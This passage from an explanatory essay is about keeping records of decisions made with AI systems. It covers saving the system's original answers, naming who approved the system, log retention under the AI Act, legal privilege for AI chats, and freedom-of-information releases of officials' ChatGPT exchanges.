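| Reviewer's reasons | Tonight's talks could move the forecast to 60% or 10%, and waiting saves $0.72m on average | Employer confirms that the job ended in March |
| Decision | Wait, and commit on 2 June. Signed by the operations manager | Continue payments. Signed by the case handler |
| Outcome | Whether the strait closed, and what each ship's route cost | Whether later evidence showed an overpayment |

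Staff should store the system's original answers, since a rerun may not reproduce them. They should also save each entry before the outcome is known and add later corrections separately. Otherwise, a manager could improve her reasons after learning that the strait had closed.

The record also has to name the people who chose the system, approved the costs and set the limits on its use. If the form lists only the manager who clicked "approve", an investigator will start with her and may look no further. Robodebt shows that a written record isn't enough, because the lawyers' written warning didn't reach the cabinet. The shipping company could require any unresolved legal or safety objection to appear on the first page of the board's papers.

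Under the AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems will have to keep the systems' logs for at least six months. That is too short for many disputes. In England, for example, a customer usually has six years to sue over a broken contract, so the shipping company should keep the record at least that long. The agency has to balance record-keeping against the household's privacy and delete personal data it no longer needs.

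A complete record can help people who want to sue a manager, and private chats with an AI system may not be protected. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled that legal privilege didn't cover documents that a defendant had created with Claude before sending them to his lawyers. But a missing record also looks bad in court, and a manager who made a sensible decision that turned out badly needs evidence of what she knew at the time.

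Officials' exchanges with an AI model may become public. In 2025, New Scientist used Britain's freedom of information law to obtain ChatGPT exchanges by Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. His department first refused a broader request because it covered both personal and official use, then released the exchanges he had made as a minister. The same year, journalists in Washington state used the state's public records law to obtain thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from the cities of Everett and Bellingham.

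Officials can fairly argue against releasing everything, because they need to be able to test half-formed ideas. British law lets departments withhold material about policies they are still developing if the public interest favours secrecy. A minister who asks a chatbot to explain a technical term hasn't necessarily taken its advice. But if he asks whether to cut a benefit and then cuts it, the answer may have influenced him as much as a civil servant's memo, which the department would normally file. Departments could likewise file any chatbot exchange that contributed to a decision, and keep personal questions on a separate account.
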